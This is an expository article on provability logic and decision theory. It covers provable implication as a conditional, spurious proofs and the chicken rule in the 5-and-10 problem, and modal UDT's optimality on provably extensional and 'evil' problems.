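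### Inferring the outcome from the action

Someone who accepts "if x were true, y would be true" and then learns that x is true can infer y. On the nearest-worlds account, this inference is valid because every world is closer to itself than any other world is. If x is true, the closest world where x holds is the actual one, so y holds there.

For provable implication, the corresponding principle is □(x → y) → (x → y), which GL does not prove. When x is ⊤ and y is ⊥, the principle reduces to □⊥ → ⊥, which expresses the consistency of PA. By Löb's theorem, PA proves an instance of the principle only if it proves x → y. No world in a model of GL has access to itself, since w, w, w, … would be an endless chain. So when □ is evaluated at the world where the agent acts, it does not cover that world.

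Even for the simplest agent, which acts exactly when PA proves that acting implies U, this implication can be true but unprovable in PA. Suppose that U is always false. If PA is sound, the implication is true, because the agent acts only when PA proves it. But PA can't prove it. If A is the statement that the agent acts, then A is equivalent to □⊥ in this case, so A → U is equivalent to the statement that PA is consistent, which a sound PA can't prove.

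A separate system, GLS, adds □X → X to the theorems of GL and drops the rule of necessitation. *Provability Interpretation of Propositional and Modal Logics* (2017) relates GL to theories in general and GLS to sound ones. Someone who trusts PA can therefore reason in GLS and infer y from x and □(x → y), but an agent confined to PA cannot make this inference.

Adding □X → X to GL as an axiom would make the logic inconsistent. Necessitation would give □(□X → X), Löb's axiom would turn this into □X, and the new axiom would then give X, for any X. Switching to a different logic of provability would not avoid the problem. *Lewisian Fixed Points I* (2019) describes GL as the smallest extension of K4, the modal logic of transitive accessibility, that can define fixed points for variables inside □. Any extension of K4 that solves the equations of modal agents in this way must therefore include Löb's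 axiom.

Provability logicians also study a two-place connective, ▷, which looks like a possible "if". Roughly, x ▷ y means that PA plus x can *interpret* PA plus y, which is to say that under some translation the first theory proves all the axioms of the second. Joosten and Visser (2000), in *The Interpretability Logic Of All Reasonable Arithmetical Theories*, report that Frank Veltman was working on conditionals when he found a possible-worlds semantics for ▷. They add that ▷ is "not a proper conditional".

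Two principles in the paper show that ▷ would be a bad conditional for an agent to use. The first is □(x → y) → (x ▷ y), so if x is refutable, x ▷ y still holds for every y. The second, which the paper derives, is ⊤ ▷ □⊥. If ▷ is read as "if", this means that if anything at all is true, PA is inconsistent. So even when PA is sound, x ▷ y can hold when x is true and y is false, whereas □(x → y) cannot.

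### The axioms of Galles and Pearl

In *An axiomatic characterization of causal counterfactuals* (1998), Galles and Pearl study three properties of counterfactuals about interventions. At a workshop on decision theory in May 2015, a participant proposed using these properties as a sanity check for conditionals about logical facts, and later tested provable implication against them. The test replaces "if X were set to x, Y would be y" with □(x → y), where x and y are now sentences.

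| Axiom | For interventions | For provable implication |
|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | Setting X to x makes X equal x | □(x → x) |
| Composition | If setting X to x makes W equal w, then setting W to w as well makes no difference to Y | □(x → w) → (□((x ∧ w) → y) ↔ □(x → y)) |
| Reversibility | If setting X and W makes Y equal y, and setting X and Y makes W equal w, then setting X alone makes Y equal y | (□((x ∧ w) → y) ∧ □((x ∧ y) → w)) → □(x → y) |

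Effectiveness holds because x → x is a tautology. Composition holds because x → w implies that (x ∧ w) → y and x → y are equivalent. This implication is also a tautology, so GL proves it inside □, and distributing □ gives the axiom. These two successes mean little, since material implication also satisfies both axioms.

Reversibility can fail. Let x be ⊤, and let y and w both be ⊥. Both premises hold because (⊤ ∧ ⊥) → ⊥ is a tautology, but the conclusion is □⊥, which is false if PA is consistent. Together, the premises mean that y and w are provably equivalent given x, which can be true without either being provable.

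The workshop participant concluded that reversibility holds for x, y and w *if and only if* □((x → y) ∨ (x → w)). This condition is sufficient. Without its boxes, the reversibility statement is false only when x is true and y and w are both false, and the disjunction is false in exactly the same case. So if PA proves the disjunction, it also proves the unboxed statement, and distributing □ gives reversibility.

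The condition is not necessary, however. GL distributes □ over → in one direction only: □(P → Q) implies □P → □Q, but not the other way round. For a counterexample, let x be ⊤, y be □⊥ and w be ⊥:

1. The premise □((x ∧ w) → y) holds, because its "if" clause is contradictory.
2. The premise □((x ∧ y) → w) is equivalent to □(□⊥ → ⊥), which implies □⊥ by Löb's axiom.
3. The conclusion □(x → y) is equivalent to □□⊥, which follows from □⊥.

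GL therefore proves this instance of reversibility. But the proposed condition reduces to □(□⊥ ∨ ⊥). This is equivalent to □□⊥, which is false if PA is sound.

Other counterfactuals also fail reversibility, including, as Galles and Pearl note, those of the nearest-worlds account. Halpern (2000), in *Axiomatizing Causal Reasoning*, proves reversibility for equations that have exactly one solution after every intervention, and his proof depends on that uniqueness. His equations X = Y and Y = X have two solutions, one with both variables 0 and one with both 1. Setting either variable to 1 makes the other 1, but without an intervention X need not be 1. Two programs that each cooperate exactly if the other does would satisfy equations of this kind. For two FairBots, which cooperate only on finding a proof, cooperation is the only solution by Löb's theorem.

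Galles and Pearl also claimed that, without feedback between the variables, interventions put no restrictions on counterfactuals beyond those of David Lewis's account. Halpern later corrected this claim. Reversibility also holds in causal models without feedback, and these models match only a special class of nearest-worlds models. *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) uses this match to translate a definition of causation from equations to possible worlds.

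Halpern's full list of axioms for equations with unique solutions includes two that the 2015 test left out, and provable implication can fail both. *Definiteness* requires that, for any setting of X, there is some value that Y would have. Let x be "DefectBot defects" and y be "FairBot defects against DefectBot". PA proves x but can't decide y, so it proves neither x → y nor x → ¬y. Stalnaker assumed there is always a single closest world, so one of "if x, then y" and "if x, then not y" has to be true. David Lewis allowed ties, so both can be false. If nobody flips a coin, for example, the worlds where it lands heads may be as close as those where it lands tails. But there is no tie in FairBot's case, because FairBot does defect, and PA+1 proves it. Gaps like this are one reason modal UDT needs a default action.

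The *Equality* axiom requires that Y not take two different values under the same supposition, so "if x, then the payoff is 1" rules out "if x, then the payoff is 2". Provable implication breaks this axiom exactly when PA refutes x, because PA then proves every implication from x. *Conditionals* gives an everyday example. There are necessarily infinitely many primes, so "if there are finitely many primes, I will win the jackpot" is strictly true.

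An intervention avoids making "if x, then y" true merely because x is false, since it removes the equation that makes x false. Doing the same for A() would require deciding which other mathematical facts change along with its output. The nearest-worlds account doesn't help, because it also makes "if x, then y" true when x holds in no accessible world. Some philosophers add impossible worlds for this reason.

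## Spurious proofs and the rules that block them

If PA proves that an agent won't take an action, it also proves every possible payoff for that action. Slepnev's 2010 program and modal UDT handle this by acting on the largest payoff they can find. An agent that uses just one provable payoff per action can choose very badly, even when the right choice is obvious. Benja Fallenstein was the first to notice this danger, according to *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012).

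### The 5-and-10 problem

An agent may take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and it cares only about money. The world program U() calls A() and returns the value of the bill A() takes, so U() = 5 if A() = 5, and U() = 10 if A() = 10.

Suppose the agent has a provability oracle and a list of *full sets* of implications. Each full set assigns one payoff to taking $5 and one to taking $10. The agent goes down the list until it reaches a set that PA proves, then takes the bill with the larger payoff in that set. This procedure seems careful because the agent compares both options and relies only on theorems.

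Now let this sentence, S, be at the top of the list:

*If A() = 5, then U() = 5, and if A() = 10, then U() = 0.*

The second half looks absurd to anybody who has read the code of U(). PA proves it anyway:

1. □S → A() = 5. This follows from the agent's code. If PA proves S, the agent stops at S and takes $5, because 5 is more than 0.
2. A() = 5 → U() = 5. This follows from the code of U(), and it is the first half of S.
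3. A() = 5 → (A() = 10 → U() = 0). If the agent takes $5, it does not take $10, so the second half of S has a false "if" clause and is true.
4. A() = 5 → S, from steps 2 and 3.
5. □S → S, from steps 1 and 4.
6. S, from step 5 by Löb's theorem.

Since PA proves S, the agent takes $5.

A shorter argument also shows this. Given the code of U(), the first half of S is true whatever the agent does, and the second half is true exactly if the agent does not take $10. So S is provably equivalent to A() = 5. The agent takes $5 if PA proves S and, as it turns out, only if PA proves S, so its choice behaves like Henkin's sentence, which is equivalent to its own provability.

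Demski and Garrabrant call a proof like that of S a *spurious proof*. The agent takes $5 because it can prove that taking $10 would yield nothing, and it can prove this only because it takes $5. Every theorem is true, and the agent receives the $5 it expected. It never sees what taking $10 would have yielded, so experience doesn't correct its choice. More thinking doesn't help either, because the proof contains no mistake.

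In their version, the agent spends a long time looking for a proof that $5 is worth more than $10, and takes $10 by default. They admit that this is slightly rigged, since an agent that took $10 on finding a proof that $10 is worth more, and $5 by default, would take $10 by the same Löbian argument. The version above is rigged too, because its result depends on the order of the list. If the list began with "$5 yields 5 and $10 yields 10", PA would prove that set from the code of U(), and the agent would take $10.

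### Short proofs and borrowed proofs

Demski and Garrabrant say that having the agent look at short proofs first works for the simple U(), but not for worlds that are harder to compute. In the simple case, the direct proof that $10 yields 10 takes only a few lines, so the agent should find it before anything as roundabout as the proof of S.

*An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* shows how an agent that favours short proofs may find a spurious one first. Suppose U() carries out a long and complicated calculation before returning 10. The direct proof has to follow the calculation and becomes much longer, but the spurious proof stays about the same length because it can ignore that branch of the program. If the calculation ends by returning 0 instead of 10, the agent may even take the right bill for the wrong reason.

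The post's main example is an agent that receives a proof from another program and checks it, much like the "listener" that Slepnev had proposed as a more realistic design. If the proof is valid and shows that one action yields u while every other action yields at most u, the agent takes that action. Otherwise it works out the problem for itself. The other program searches for a proof of the sentence X, "taking $5 yields 5, and not taking $5 yields at most 5". If X has a proof, the program finds it, the agent takes $5, and X is true. PA can prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem it proves X. The agent checks the proof, finds it valid, and takes $5.

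So even if an agent accepts only valid proofs, whoever selects those proofs can control what it does. An innocent design decision about which proofs to try first can have the same effect.

Uncertainty about the world doesn't remove the problem. Demski and Garrabrant point out that an agent that is 95% sure it faces the two bills can still make the same mistake when it reasons about that case.

### The chicken rule

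Nesov found a repair in the spring of 2011: "To avoid confusion, immediately perform any action that implies absurdity." Before considering any payoffs, an agent with this rule checks each action and takes it at once if PA proves that the agent won't take it. This became known as the *chicken rule*, or "playing chicken with the universe", after the game in which two drivers head for each other and the one who swerves loses.

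Nesov (2012), in *Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method*, traces the idea behind the chicken rule to the halting problem. No program can correctly predict, for every program, whether it halts, because a program could obtain the prediction about itself and then do the opposite. Similarly, an agent that follows the chicken rule takes an action if its own theory proves that it won't.

If PA is sound, it refutes no action, so the agent never has to carry out its threat. If PA did refute one or more actions, the agent would take the first of these that it checked, and PA would have proved something false.

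It follows that PA proves at most one payoff for each action. If it proved both that taking $10 yields 10 and that it yields 0, it would refute taking $10. The code of U() already gives a proof that taking $10 yields 10, so PA proves no other payoff for that action. The only implications available to the agent are the ones we would read off the code, so it takes $10. *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* uses the same two steps for Newcomb's problem. The right payoffs follow from the world program without any knowledge of the agent, and soundness rules out all others.

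The derivation of S now fails at step 1. Suppose the agent checks $10 first. If PA proved S, it would prove both that taking $10 pays 0 and that it pays 10, and so prove that the agent does not take $10. The rule would then make the agent take $10, but step 1 requires it to take $5.

### Why the agent cannot verify its own safety

The argument for the rule assumes that PA is sound, which PA can't prove. PA can't even prove that it does not refute taking $10. An inconsistent PA would refute every action, so this claim implies that PA is consistent, which a consistent PA can't prove. So although the agent is safe from spurious proofs, its theory can't prove that it is.

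A commenter on *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* worked out how much of this is provable in PA. Let P be the sentence "the agent takes the action it checks first."

1. □¬P → P, from the agent's code.
2. □□¬P → □P, by necessitation and the distribution of □.
3. □¬P → □□¬P, since provable sentences are provably provable.
4. □¬P → □P, from steps 2 and 3.
5. □¬P → □⊥, because PA would prove both P and its negation.

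So PA proves that if PA refutes the action checked first, then PA is inconsistent. PA+1 can therefore rule out such a refutation. For an agent with two actions, another comment shows only that refuting the second action would make PA+1 inconsistent, so ruling out that refutation requires PA+2.

The 5-and-10 problem shows the same thing in modal form. An agent that checks $10 before $5 takes $10 if PA proves that it won't take $10. It takes $5 if PA proves that it won't take $5 but doesn't prove that it won't take $10. Otherwise it compares the payoffs and takes $10. With T for "the agent takes $10", this gives T ↔ (□¬T ∨ ¬□T). Modal UDT's choice in Newcomb's problem satisfies the same equation, and there too PA+2 is the weakest theory in the series that predicts the choice.

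One reader objected that the post had just proved that the agent one-boxes, and therefore doesn't two-box, which should trigger the rule and make it two-box. But the agent responds only to proofs in PA, and the post's argument isn't one, because it assumes that PA is sound. The argument can be carried out in ordinary set theory. An agent that searched for proofs in set theory would also be safe, but showing this would require assuming that set theory is sound.

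Under the rule, PA refutes no action, so adding "the agent takes this action" to PA gives a consistent theory for every action, including those the agent won't take. A commenter first welcomed this as a way to construct counterfactual worlds, but later thought it a smaller discovery, because replacing the agent with an equivalent program that is opaque to PA would give much the same result. That replacement would require finding every copy of the agent in the world program, which is what the proofs are for.

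Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, accepts that the rule works but finds it unsatisfying because the agent seems to deliberately sabotage its self-knowledge. He also leaves open whether an agent with access to its own source code would keep the rule or delete it.

### Playing chicken without an oracle

An agent that can check only finitely many proofs can still play chicken if it knows what length of proof to search up to. In Newcomb's problem, the correct implications follow from the world program alone, so one can write out their proofs and measure their lengths. Let L be the length of the longer proof. Nesov has the agent search all proofs of length up to a little more than 2L before it decides. If it finds a proof that it won't take some action, it takes that action.

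Suppose PA had a proof, no longer than L, that one-boxing yields nothing. There is also a proof, no longer than L, that one-boxing yields a million. Together they give a proof, not much longer than 2L, that the agent does not one-box. The agent would find this proof and one-box, so PA would have proved something false, which contradicts its soundness. So there is no spurious proof of length L or less, and an agent that considers proofs in order of length reaches the correct implications first.

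A commenter pointed out that this may be circular. The search length is part of the agent's program, so increasing it may also increase L by making proofs about the agent longer. Nesov agreed that this could happen. It doesn't happen in Newcomb's problem, where the relevant proofs don't use the agent's program, but other problems need a bound that still holds after the search is lengthened.

A 2023 proposal, whose author had independently rediscovered the chicken rule, removes the need to know L beforehand. The program goes through its actions one at a time. For each action, it searches all proofs in order of length, looking both for a payoff that the action implies and for a refutation of the action. If it finds a refutation, it takes the action immediately. If it finds a payoff, it finishes checking the proofs of that length, records the payoff and moves on to the next action. At the end,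 it takes the action with the highest recorded payoff. The program always halts if PA proves some payoff for every action.

The proposal adapts Rosser's trick, which compares the lengths of proofs for and against a sentence. Suppose the shortest proof of any payoff for an action has length n. Then PA, if consistent, has no proof of length n or less that refutes the action. If it had one, the program would halt and take the action, and PA could verify this by following the finite run, so PA would be inconsistent. The argument therefore needs only the consistency of PA, whereas the agent with an oracle needs soundness.

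This adds a definite bound. The program cannot use a proof that first refutes the action and then derives a payoff from the contradiction, because such a proof would contain a shorter refutation of the action.

The bound can still fail, because a spurious proof may reach its conclusion without refuting the action on the way. Combining that proof with the direct proof of the correct payoff would still refute the action, but the refutation would be longer than n, so the program would stop searching before finding it. The proposal allows for a longer search, say up to n + 100. But to be sure of finding the combined refutation, the program has to continue for about the length of the direct proof, which again requires knowing something like L.

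### Searching from the best outcome down

Modal UDT has no explicit chicken rule. Its protection comes from testing outcomes from best to worst.

With the two bills, the agent tests a payoff of 10 before it tests 5 or 0. PA proves that taking $10 yields 10, so the search never gets past 10. A proof that taking $10 yields 0 would make no difference, because the agent never tests for it. The only spurious implication that could mislead the agent is that taking $5 yields 10. If PA proved this and the agent tested it first, the agent would take $5 and get 5. PA would then have proved a falsehood, which can't happen if PA is sound.

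In a larger problem, a spurious proof would not lead the agent to accept a worse outcome than some other action provably brings about, because the agent would have tested the better outcome earlier and found a proof for it.

Harmless spurious proofs can remain, as in the problem with left and right when the agent considers right first. A comment on *Using modal fixed points to formalize logical causality* makes the same point with the two bills. It concludes that the agent either gets the best possible outcome or finds no spurious implications. A reply adds that only the "malignant" ones have to be eliminated.

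People describe this order as playing chicken implicitly, because if PA refutes an action, it also proves that the action implies the best outcome on the list. The agent checks that outcome first, so the refuted action is immediately a candidate. The agent either takes it, which contradicts PA's soundness, or has already found another action that provably leads to the best outcome. A refutation can therefore exist only if the agent gets the best outcome anyway.

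With the explicit rule, if PA is sound, it refutes no action. The same is true of modal UDT if no action can bring about the outcome at the top of the list, as in Newcomb's problem, where that outcome is getting both sums.

The agent in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* needed the explicit rule because it looks for just one payoff per action and doesn't check for a better one after finding it.

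### What an agent's search order does to it

Benson-Tilsen derives the failure with the two bills from the assumption that PA proves the agent takes $5, rather than from S. On that assumption, PA refutes taking $10 and so proves that taking $10 yields 0. If the agent finds this proof, it takes $5, and Löb's theorem then shows that PA proves the agent takes $5 without the assumption. He marks the steps from "there is a proof" to "the agent finds it", which require detailed information about the order of the search. In particular, the agent has to know that it would find a proof that $10 yields 0 before a proof of any other payoff for $10. If such steps were always allowed, PA could also prove by a similar argument that the agent takes $10, and would contradict itself.

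He then works out exactly what an agent without the chicken rule does when it has this information. The agent has an oracle and, for each action, a list of possible payoffs in a fixed order. It goes through each list in order and records the first payoff that the action provably implies. Then it takes the action with the highest recorded payoff. The world is *transparent*, meaning that for every action, PA proves the payoff that the world program assigns to it.

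For each action, the agent can record only the correct payoff or the payoff at the top of that action's list, which it tests first. If PA proves that an action leads to an incorrect payoff, this and the proof of the correct payoff together imply that the agent doesn't take the action. PA then proves that the action leads to every payoff on the list, so the agent records the top one.

With two actions and no ties, the agent takes the worse action exactly when the top entry on the better action's list is lower than both the worse action's correct payoff and the top entry on the worse action's list. To see why, suppose that PA refutes the better action. The agent then records that low top entry for the better action and one of the two higher numbers for the worse action, so it takes the worse action. This reasoning can be carried out in PA, so PA proves that if it refutes the better action,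 the agent doesn't take that action. By Löb's theorem, PA therefore refutes the better action.

For the two bills, with 0, 1, 5 and 10 as the possible payoffs, this gives:

| Payoff tested first for $5 | Payoff tested first for $10 | The agent takes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | $5 |
| 10 | 0 | $5 |
| 0 | 1 | $10 |
| 5 | 10 | $10 |

In the top row, the agent begins with the correct payoff for $5, but the single bad entry for $10 is enough to mislead it. In the third row, both lists begin with a payoff that is too low, yet the agent chooses well. If PA refuted taking $10, the agent would record 1 for $10 but might record 0 for $5, so PA can't derive that the agent would take $5, which the Löbian argument needs to get started.

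When there are more than two actions, Benson-Tilsen compares them in pairs in much the same way. He proves that exactly one action passes all its comparisons, and that the agent takes it. Anyone who knows the correct payoffs and the top entries can find this action in a single pass through the list of actions, without an oracle.

A designer who doesn't know the payoffs in advance needs lists that work for any payoffs. Benson-Tilsen shows that the only way to get this is to begin every list with a payoff at least as high as any possible one, which can be the symbol ∞ if there is no maximum. If some list began with less, another action might have a correct payoff above the lowest first entry on any list. That action would then rank higher than the one with the lowest first entry, however much the latter pays.

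Lists that begin with ∞ have the same effect as playing chicken. If PA proved that the agent wouldn't take some action, the agent would record ∞ for that action and then take an action for which it had recorded ∞. PA would have proved that the action taken yields ∞, which is false. So if PA is sound, it never proves that the agent won't take a given action, and the agent records the correct payoff for every action.

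### Whether optimal agents must play chicken

That result covers only agents that record one payoff per action and pick the highest. Later in 2014 he replaced it with an argument about a much wider class of agents. The agent can be any program that chooses from finitely many actions and learns about the world only by asking an oracle whether an action provably implies a payoff. It must halt on every pattern of answers that a transparent world could produce. For each action in such a world, either the oracle confirms only the correct payoff, or PA refutes the action and the oracle confirms every payoff.

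When all its actions look refuted, the program takes some action, say b. Suppose it also takes b when the oracle gives the correct payoff for b and all the other actions look refuted. PA can then prove that if PA refutes every action other than b, the oracle's answers follow one of these two patterns, so the program takes b and none of the others. By Löb's theorem, PA does refute the other actions, and the program takes b.

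This reasoning uses the correct payoff for b but not the payoffs for the other actions. We can therefore change the world so that another action has a higher payoff than b and the program still takes b, so the program is not optimal in the new world.

To avoid this, the program must take a different action, c, when only b has its correct payoff and the rest look refuted. The same argument then applies with the correct payoffs for both b and c filled in. If the program returns to b or c while some other action still looks refuted, that other action could have a much higher payoff and the program would never take it. A program that does best in every simple world must therefore check each action in turn and take it if it looks refuted. If none does, the program must take the action with the highest provable payoff. The designer can choose only the order of the checks, which may depend on the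 payoffs of actions already checked.

So within this class the chicken rule is unavoidable. This result doesn't count against modal UDT's order of search, which plays chicken implicitly and starts from a fixed, finite list of outcomes. The argument for the wider class allows unbounded payoffs, so for any action's payoff, another action could have a higher one.

Transparency is a strong assumption, and it often fails when the world contains another agent with an oracle. PA can't prove that the other agent's oracle doesn't confirm everything, because PA can't prove its own consistency. PA may therefore be unable to prove what the other agent does, or what follows from the first agent's choice. The requirement that the program halt on every possible pattern of answers may also be too strict, since an agent could do well while failing to halt on patterns that never occur.

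### Contradictions that do not mention the action

*Two issues with playing chicken with the universe* argues that spurious implications can get past the chicken rule. It describes an agent that always pictures a number just before choosing the corresponding bill, and at no other time. From scans of its brain, the agent can prove that it will picture 5, and also that if it chooses $10, it will have pictured 10. Assuming that it chooses $10 then leads to a contradiction, from which any payoff follows. According to the post, the chicken rule doesn't prevent this because the agent has proved something only about a correlate of its choice, not about the choice itself. The post makes the same point with a perfect predictor in place of the mental image.

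The objection fails for an agent with an oracle. If the agent's theory proves that supposing $10 leads to a contradiction, it also proves that the agent doesn't take $10. The oracle reports this proof however indirect it is, and the rule then makes the agent take $10. So if an agent follows the rule, a sound theory that it uses can't contain all the facts in the example. The objection has some force against agents with a limited search, which may find the contradiction but stop before concluding that they don't take $10. A margin like Nesov's is meant to prevent this.

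The post also complains that the rule is a hack, because it rules out one kind of contradiction without defining how to construct a counterfactual. This more general complaint is harder to answer. The explicit rule leaves at most one provable payoff for each action, and searching from the best outcome down makes any extra provable payoffs harmless. With either rule, a sound agent doesn't reject a better action because of a spurious proof in problems like that of the two bills. But the remaining implication, from an action to its payoff, is about the models of PA in which the agent takes that action. If the agent doesn't in fact take it, these models are all non-standard, and neither rule ensures that the rest of the world in them is as it would have been if the agent had taken the action.

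## Fair problems, where the method provably works

An agent that follows a decision theory can do badly for reasons unrelated to its choices. *Functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong* describes a hypothetical government that tortures everyone who accepts a particular decision theory. The theory's followers would be worse off, but that isn't evidence about how well they choose, because they would be tortured whatever they did. In a fair problem, agents that take the same action get the same outcome. Benja Fallenstein, Kenny Easwaran and Nate Soares proved that modal UDT, given strong enough axioms, gets the best outcome any agent can in every problem that is provably fair in this sense.

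### Provably extensional problems

Take a problem with two actions, acting and not acting, and two outcomes, good and bad. Let P(a) be the condition for the good outcome, where a stands for "the agent acts". The problem is *provably extensional* if GL proves

(a ↔ b) → (P(a) ↔ P(b))

If a and b describe what two agents do, the formula means that when both act or neither does, they get the same outcome. The same idea extends to more actions and outcomes, with a variable for each action and a condition for each outcome.

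If a occurs in P only outside □, the formula is a tautology, so the problem is provably extensional. Slepnev's version of Newcomb's problem meets this condition because its world program fills the boxes by running the agent.

Suppose instead that the good outcome occurs exactly if PA proves that the agent acts, so that P(a) is □a. Compare an agent that always acts with one that acts exactly if PA is consistent. If PA is consistent, both act, but PA proves that the first acts and doesn't prove that the second does, so only the first gets the good outcome. The problem is therefore not provably extensional.

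In a provably extensional problem, each action has one outcome, no matter who takes it or why. It may still be hard to work out that outcome.

### The optimality theorem

For every provably extensional problem, there is a true sentence φ such that modal UDT gets the best outcome any agent can get when φ is added to PA as an axiom and modal UDT searches for proofs in the resulting system, PA+φ. PA+φ proves X exactly when PA proves φ → X, so modal UDT's tests take the form □(φ → (A → U)), and it remains a modal decision theory. Fallenstein, Easwaran and Soares first proved a version for agents with bounded proof length, and Fallenstein then gave the version in provability logic.

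A small example shows why PA alone may not be enough. Suppose the good outcome occurs exactly if the agent acts and PA is consistent, so U is A ∧ ¬□⊥. If PA is sound, acting gets the good outcome and not acting gets the bad one. Modal UDT, searching in PA and considering acting first, runs these tests:

1. "Acting gets the good outcome" is equivalent to A → ¬□⊥. If PA were inconsistent, this test would succeed and the agent would act, so PA proves □⊥ → A. If PA also proved A → ¬□⊥, it would prove its own consistency, so the test fails.
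2. "Not acting gets the good outcome" is equivalent to A. If PA proved A, the agent would not act, and PA would be unsound.
3. "Acting gets the bad outcome" is equivalent to A → □⊥. If PA proved this, the agent would act, and PA would have to be inconsistent for the implication to be true.
4. "Not acting gets the bad outcome" is a tautology, so the agent does not act.

The agent gets the bad outcome because PA can't prove what acting leads to. If φ is ¬□⊥, the first test succeeds and the agent acts.

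For the general proof, let φ be the conjunction of the true sentences of the form "an agent that always takes action i gets outcome j", one for each action. Let *best* be the best of these outcomes, and let i be the first action, in the order the agent considers them, that leads to it.

1. No agent gets anything better than *best*. Every agent takes some action, and by extensionality it gets the outcome that the map gives for that action.
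2. PA+φ proves that if modal UDT takes action i, it gets *best*. If it takes i, it does the same as an agent that always takes i. By extensionality it gets the same outcome, and φ states that this outcome is *best*.
3. The search therefore stops at this implication if it hasn't stopped before.
4. It can't stop before. If it did, the agent would take some action k because PA+φ proves that k leads to some outcome. Since PA is sound and φ is true, the agent would really get that outcome. The outcome can't be better than *best*, by step 1, so it would have to be *best* itself. But then k would be an earlier action than i that leads to *best*, and there is no such action.

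A spurious proof could have done harm at step 4. That step uses the same soundness argument that protected modal UDT when it chose between the two bills.

### How much the agent needs to know

The theorem shows that modal UDT fails in a provably extensional problem only when it has too few true axioms. Once it has enough, it chooses correctly, and adding more true axioms can't make it choose wrongly. The theorem doesn't provide a way of discovering good actions, because anyone who can write down φ already knows what each action leads to and could build an agent that always takes the best one.

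*Improving the modal UDT optimality result* shows that modal UDT can match a rival modal decision theory with less information, just one entry in the map. On any provably extensional problem, modal UDT does at least as well as the rival if modal UDT's axioms suffice to prove which action the rival takes and which outcome it gets. By extensionality, these axioms also prove that modal UDT would get the same outcome if it took the same action. The search stops at this implication, or earlier at one whose outcome is at least as good.

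Fallenstein and Marcello Herreshoff also found that the agent doesn't need axioms written for the particular problem and can instead use PA+n for some large enough n. The sentences that make up the map are formulas without variables. As we saw with Newcomb's problem, such a formula has the same truth value at every world from some rank on. The axioms of PA+n hold exactly at the worlds of rank n or higher, so for large enough n, PA+n proves or disproves each sentence in the map.

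A sufficient n can be calculated from how deeply the boxes are nested. If a formula without variables has boxes nested at most n deep, its truth value doesn't change from rank n onwards. So modal UDT with PA+n is optimal in every provably extensional problem whose map has boxes nested at most n deep. A designer who can bound this depth can choose n without knowing the map. According to Fallenstein, the optimality result should also hold for the version of the agent with an explicit chicken rule.

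### Evil problems

No n is large enough for every fair problem. In *Problematic Problems for TDT*, drnickbone had shown how to construct, for any decision theory, an apparently fair problem in which a simple rival does better. (TDT, or timeless decision theory, is a close relative of UDT.) Fallenstein translated the construction into GL and called such problems "evil".

Let T be any modal decision theory for two actions. In the evil problem for T, an agent gets the good outcome exactly if it does the opposite of what T does in this same problem. If B is "T acts in this problem", the condition for the good outcome is

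P(a) = ¬(a ↔ B)

What T does may depend on the problem, so the definition can be circular. The fixed point theorem still gives a sentence B without variables that satisfies it, because outcomes appear in T only inside □. The action a occurs only outside □, so the problem is provably extensional.

T can't do the opposite of what it does, so it gets the bad outcome. If T acts, an agent that never acts gets the good outcome, and if T doesn't act, an agent that always acts gets it. This construction works for every modal decision theory T, so none is optimal in all provably extensional problems.

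For example, when modal UDT with PA considers acting first and faces its own evil problem, PA proves that the agent gets the bad outcome whatever it does. To prove that an action gets the good outcome, PA would therefore have to prove that the agent doesn't take that action, just as it would to prove that an action gets both sums in Newcomb's problem. If PA can't prove that either action gets the good outcome, the agent finds that acting trivially gets the bad outcome, and acts. Its choice satisfies the same equation as in Newcomb's problem, so if PA is sound, the agent acts, and PA+2 proves it.

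Modal UDT with PA+2 can therefore prove that not acting gets the good outcome in this problem, so it doesn't act. But it also has an evil problem, in which the version with PA+4 does better, and so on. Although some version of modal UDT is optimal for each fair problem, every version does badly in at least one.

One reply is that an evil problem contains a calculation slightly too hard for its target. An agent that had the result of that calculation could do as well as its rival, so the rival succeeds by having more information, not by choosing more wisely.

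Others doubt that the problem is fair. *A General Counterexample to Any Decision Theory and Some Responses* (Skalse, 2021) gives a version that doesn't involve provability. A transparent box contains $1,000. An opaque box contains $2,000 if a certain decision theory, XDT, does not permit taking it, and nothing if XDT does permit it. The agent knows this and can take only one box. If XDT permits only the transparent box, its followers get $1,000 when they could have had $2,000. If it permits only the opaque box, they get nothing when they could have had $1,000. If it permits both, the opaque box is empty, so always taking the transparent box does at least as well and possibly better.

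This problem seems fair. Any agent can take a better option than the one XDT recommends. The contents of the boxes are the same for every agent, and one can set up the boxes without knowing which theory the agent follows. Some causal decision theorists complain that Newcomb's problem offers richer options to people who one-box, but Skalse points out that they can't make that complaint here. Setting up the problem requires working out what XDT recommends, but not predicting the agent.

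Skalse considers whether followers of different theories face the same problem. Their surroundings and observations are the same, but if they know which theory they follow, they have different beliefs about what they will do. One could compare the results only of agents with the same beliefs, but this would also rule out comparisons in Newcomb's problem between a one-boxer and a two-boxer who can each foresee their own choice.

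A similar dispute arises over games between agents. One participant in a discussion of *LDT and everything else can be irrational* rejects the claim that logical decision theories, the family that includes UDT, are the best theories for fair problems. The participant argues that if playing against such an agent doesn't count as a fair problem, then the agent shouldn't count as a fair competitor, any more than a hare should in a race for tortoises.

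### Worlds that predict the agent

In a provably extensional problem, the world may run the agent's program, but the agent gets no reward for being easy to predict. The theorem doesn't apply to worlds that predict the agent by proving theorems about it.

In one world, the agent gets the good outcome exactly if PA proves that it acts. In a second world, it gets the good outcome exactly if PA proves that it does not act. Always acting succeeds in the first and never acting succeeds in the second, but no modal decision theory succeeds in both. The proof starts with the case where PA is inconsistent. PA then proves everything, so both worlds give the good outcome. A modal decision theory responds only to what is provable about the world, so it does the same thing in both. This reasoning can be carried out in PA. So if PA proved that the agent acts in one world and not in the other, PA would also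 prove its own consistency, which it can't do if it is consistent.

Having the worlds use a stronger predictor, PA+100, doesn't help. A comment on *PA+100 cannot always predict modal UDT* suggests that an agent could then succeed in both worlds by doing one thing if its proof search succeeds and another if it fails. But PA+100 can't rule out its own inconsistency, and if it were inconsistent, both worlds would again give the good outcome and the search would end the same way in both. PA+100 therefore can't prove that the agent acts in one world and not in the other. An ordinary program could tell the worlds apart by reading their source code, but modal decision theories can't.

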